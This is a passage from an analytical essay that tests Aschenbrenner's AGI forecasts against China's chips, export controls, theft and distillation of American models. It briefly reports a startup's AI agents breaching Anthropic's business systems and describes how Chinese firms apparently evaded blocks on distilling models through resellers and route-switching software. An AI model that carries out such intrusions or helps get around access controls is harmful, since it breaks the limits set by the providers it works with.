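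The shortage may not last. SMIC has begun testing the first Chinese-made version of the older machines it relies on, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it is probably years from commercial use. Chan argues that American export controls have slowed China's AI companies for now but have also pushed the country to build a chip industry that may eventually do without American technology. If so, Aschenbrenner's argument about power would apply better to the 2030s than to the years around 2027, when he expects AGI.

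### Chips from abroad

Foreign chips could close the gap sooner. Smuggling is hard to measure, but a reply written by Claude in the discussion under Harris's retrospective put it at $2.5 billion. At 2024 prices, that would buy 100,000 to 125,000 H100s. Adding 100,000 would increase the 420,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei and Cambricon by about a quarter, though smugglers charge more, so the money would buy fewer chips than that range suggests.

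Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. This lets them use American chips without importing any, but the chips run on the host country's electricity, so China's power plants don't contribute.

Licensed imports would change the count most. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so each one could replace at least three of the Chinese chips in the example and use less power than they do. A million H200s would provide more than twice as much computing power as Huawei and Cambricon's planned output for 2026. With enough of these American chips to run on its own electricity, China could outbuild the US as Aschenbrenner feared.

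Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten its controls as AGI approached. For a while it loosened them instead, as *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* recounts. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's set of export limits. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 a new rule had officials judge each license application for such chips separately, rather than presume they would refuse it. By the Shenzhen summit in November, Washington was tightening its policy again, with the new restrictions on AI chips that CNA reported.

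### Has Beijing woken up?

In its grades, Claude credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI. JoshYou, a commenter on Harris's retrospective, saw little or no evidence that it had. He pointed out that Beijing had discouraged and delayed imports of the H200, apparently because it cared more about building up Huawei than about reaching AGI soon.

This is some of the best evidence against the idea that Beijing is racing. A government that expected AGI within two years would probably take every good chip it could get. Beijing might also refuse chips because Washington has cut off Chinese companies before and could do so again once they depended on Nvidia. But giving up computing power now to build a domestic industry makes sense mainly for a government that thinks it has many years.

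Chan says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want AI to raise productivity across the economy, and national programs promote its use in manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services. Beijing particularly emphasizes robotics because China already makes many of the parts. Chinese companies also concentrate on cheap, efficient models that anyone can download. Chan thinks the shortage of chips and capital partly explains this, so their priorities might change if they had more of both.

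Chan does see a national mobilization in semiconductors and compares it to the Manhattan Project. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the export controls. Such a program would greatly help China in a race to AGI, but China would also want its own chips for phones, cars and weapons, so the program is weak evidence of what Beijing expects from AI.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organization, disagrees with the view that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. It argues that the Party now regards AGI as attainable and necessary, and that the state builds computing centers and funds research while companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. It cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu's words are good evidence of Alibaba's aims but weaker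 evidence of the Party's, since executives have a reason to impress investors.

The November warning in *Qiushi* comes from much closer to the leadership, and it shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is central to Aschenbrenner's essay, has reached the Party. But *Qiushi* presented it as a threat rather than a prize, and a government can take that threat seriously without deciding to race.

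If Beijing decided that AGI was near, it could act on some of its shortages immediately. It could give its AI companies far more money, encourage them to buy every H200 that Washington would license, and reserve SMIC's best production lines for AI chips. But it would still have to wait for lithography machines and memory.

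## Has China kept up by theft, by copying or by its own research?

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and no Chinese theft of a leading model's weights or training methods has come to light. But he also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and they are only months ahead. Chinese companies may have stayed that close through undiscovered thefts, by copying American models' answers, or through their own research.

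### How far behind China is

Evaluators usually measure the gap as the time since the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into an index that adjusts for their difficulty. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) used the same index to assess Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

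The table also includes an estimate by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The last two rows come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

| Chinese model | Months behind | Measure | Source |
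|---|---|---|---|
| Best models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch's index | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 | CAISI's overall measure | Digital Watch |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Epoch's index | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis's index | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Hacking skills only | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 | Progress Index | EconoTimes |

Kimi K3 looks best on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks that a model carries out as an agent. K3 is strong at those and weaker elsewhere. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In a British and American government test of hacking ability, K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,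 study shows*). Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models, but that figure measures performance, and even a small difference in performance can take months to close.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer still. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points when it appeared in October 2026, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. By early December it was 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes, apparently on a newer version of the index.

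All these estimates compare models that companies have released or at least announced. Anthropic's staff could use its Mythos Preview model from February 2026, well before any outsider. Extending the trends on Epoch's index, scaling01 expects Chinese companies to match that model around March 2027, which is 11 months after Anthropic announced it and about 13 months after its staff could first use it. The longer gap matters more for Aschenbrenner's argument, because an intelligence explosion would start with the models that companies use internally.

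### Theft

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, committed the best-documented theft. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Situational Awareness quotes the indictment on how easily he stole the files. He copied text from Google's source files into the notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught him only because he drew attention to himself by starting companies in China.

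The Ding case supports what Aschenbrenner says about weak security, since he thought Google's security was probably the best of any AI company's. But it doesn't support his forecast, because the files Ding took in 2022 and 2023 mostly concerned Google's AI chips and the systems that run them, not ways to train a better model.

Security startups have since shown that the companies remain vulnerable. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that the agents had not reached its model weights, source code or users' conversations, and that Cathedral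 had overstated the risk. Another startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI the same year.

Anthropic's answer is more reassuring about weights than about methods. Internal messages like those Cathedral accessed can contain research ideas, and a state could spend far more on an attack than a startup can.

The companies claim only limited protection against theft. In 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 of its own security scale, where level 4 was needed to have even a chance of stopping the most capable states. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), including limits on how much data can leave its systems. It designed them mainly to protect model weights from sophisticated non-state attackers, not from the state attackers who worry Aschenbrenner most.

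The lack of known thefts therefore doesn't show that none took place. A company whose ideas are stolen still has them, so it may not notice, and Aschenbrenner says that some of the software flaws that states exploit go undetected for seven years on average. A company that did discover a theft might also keep quiet. But the lack of known thefts isn't evidence of theft either. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, an assumption that no failure to find a spy could refute.

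The behavior of Chinese companies is better evidence. If they had nightly downloads, it is hard to see why they would take months to match American models, or send those models millions of questions. Moonshot also publishes its weights, so an American company could check whether they came from its own model. Wholesale theft that benefits China's AI companies therefore looks unlikely, though the Chinese government might be keeping a stolen model to itself, and someone may well have passed on a few good ideas.

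Knowledge can also reach China legally. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. A researcher who accepts brings years of experience as well as ideas, and security clearances do little to prevent such departures.

### Copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar outputs. The company can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's outputs.

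In a joint September 2026 advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on a huge scale. They say the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. American companies don't offer their models in China, so according to the advisory, the Chinese companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, with software that switched to another route when one was blocked.

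The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure had persuaded many people that a leading model could be cheap. DeepSeek did say in its own report that the figure covered only the final training run, not the research before it.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

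Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3. According to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the company attributes the model's gains to its own changes in architecture. The changes 佘 lists include a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and a more efficient form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another). A company can't get these by collecting a rival's answers. But Moonshot could have invented all of them and still have used Claude's answers to teach K3 to write code.

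Some of the agencies' details don't fit together. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, its first well-known reasoning model. But R1 came out in early 2025, and Epoch AI's data show that those three American models came out between July and September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, the last of which appeared that December, but it can't have used them for the original R1. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI gives away for anyone to run.

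They also say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. That is possible, but Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. Training a model of K3's size from scratch normally takes months, so Fable 5's answers could have contributed only to the last stages, when a company teaches a nearly finished model to reason, code and follow instructions. Those stages greatly affect benchmark scores, and a few billion tokens can make a large difference in them, while the rest of the training takes trillions.

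American companies' efforts to block distillation offer a rough test of how much it helps Chinese companies. After Anthropic strengthened its defenses in 2026, Chinese companies went more than two months without a notable new model, and some people took that as proof that they had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers the clearest counterexample. Neither observation is strong evidence, because Moonshot could have collected data before the defenses improved, or got around them. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. If they do, it will be hard to tell why, because American companies are cracking down on distillation while Washington tightens its limits on chips.

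Aschenbrenner wants to guard a model's weights and the methods used to train it. Distillation never gives the copier the weights and reveals little about the methods. An American company could therefore keep both secret and still lose part of its lead by selling access to its model. To prevent that, it has to detect and block the copiers or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers it gives them.

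An AI company could also keep its best model to itself, which prevents distillation more effectively but means giving up revenue. Companies might do so anyway just before an intelligence explosion, when a model that can do AI research would be worth more to them in their own datacenters. China could still steal the model's weights, but it couldn't distill the model without being able to query it.

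### China's own research

Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that China published more AI papers than the US but didn't seem to have driven any of the key recent breakthroughs. By then, according to Edison (2026), DeepSeek had published two methods that Epoch AI regards as real innovations. One, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model stores about earlier text, so it needs less memory. The other divides the model into many small "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a similar design and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Both methods save memory and computing power, which Chinese companies are short of.

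Reasoning models are the best test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. They learn partly by trial and error, one of the ways he expected companies to get past the data wall. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024 and kept its method secret. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how to train a model by rewarding it for correct answers to math and programming problems. The breakthrough reached China even sooner than he had predicted, but no one has shown that DeepSeek stole it. OpenAI had already made it public that the approach worked, which may have been the most useful hint. After DeepSeek published its own method, American companies had little left to protect about this technique.

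Aschenbrenner also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to fall far behind as companies stopped publishing their methods. Instead they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the strongest open models are Chinese. Edison calls this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. NickLaing, a commenter, replied that open models are still well behind and that investors clearly believe the closed companies have an advantage worth paying for. Edison answered that an advantage of a few months "buys time, not denial." Both points seem right. A few months might be decisive during an intelligence explosion, but Aschenbrenner wanted to keep China from getting these methods at all.

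Some critics thought that China couldn't use stolen secrets because AI research depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and can't easily write down. Aschenbrenner replied by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. The first is the skill needed to carry out huge training runs, which are delicate and do take experience, but he thought Chinese engineers already had it. The second is the recipe, including the model's architecture and how to scale it up, which he said could be passed on in a one-hour call. He said most improvements are separate changes, so a team that can already train large models could add them one at a time.

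Chinese companies have since proved him right about the engineering. K3 was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. His claim about the one-hour call is harder to judge. An hour may be enough to convey one good idea, but a leading model combines many, and some may need reworking for different chips or data. The skill of Chinese engineers also weakens his case for secrecy somewhat, because a team that can use a stolen recipe at once has a fair chance of finding it without help.

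### What a lead in methods is worth

Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods bring a gain of half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about six times a year. The table shows how much more computing power a country would need to make up for using older methods.

| Lead in methods | At 3.2 times a year | At 6 times a year |
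|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 36 times |

Recent evidence suggests that methods matter at least as much as Aschenbrenner thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that progress in algorithms has dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to run experiments that show which ideas work, so a country with more chips is also likely to discover more methods.

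Faster progress makes secrets more valuable, but it also makes them go out of date sooner. If the computing power needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, and a spy steals everything an American company knew a year ago, China would still need six times the company's computing power to match what it can do now. To keep up, China would need a steady supply of secrets, which is riskier to arrange than a single theft.

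American companies' lead in methods may be shorter than their lead in models, in which case the figures in the table overstate what they have to lose. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet the two scored nearly the same on its index, 148 and 150. GPT-5 was less than six months older, and even if efficiency improved sixfold a year, that gap would explain only about a 2.3-fold reduction in computing power. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have saved some computing power by training on the answers of American models. But if the comparison is even roughly right, Chinese companies already get about as much out of each chip as American ones do, and they trail mainly because they have fewer chips.
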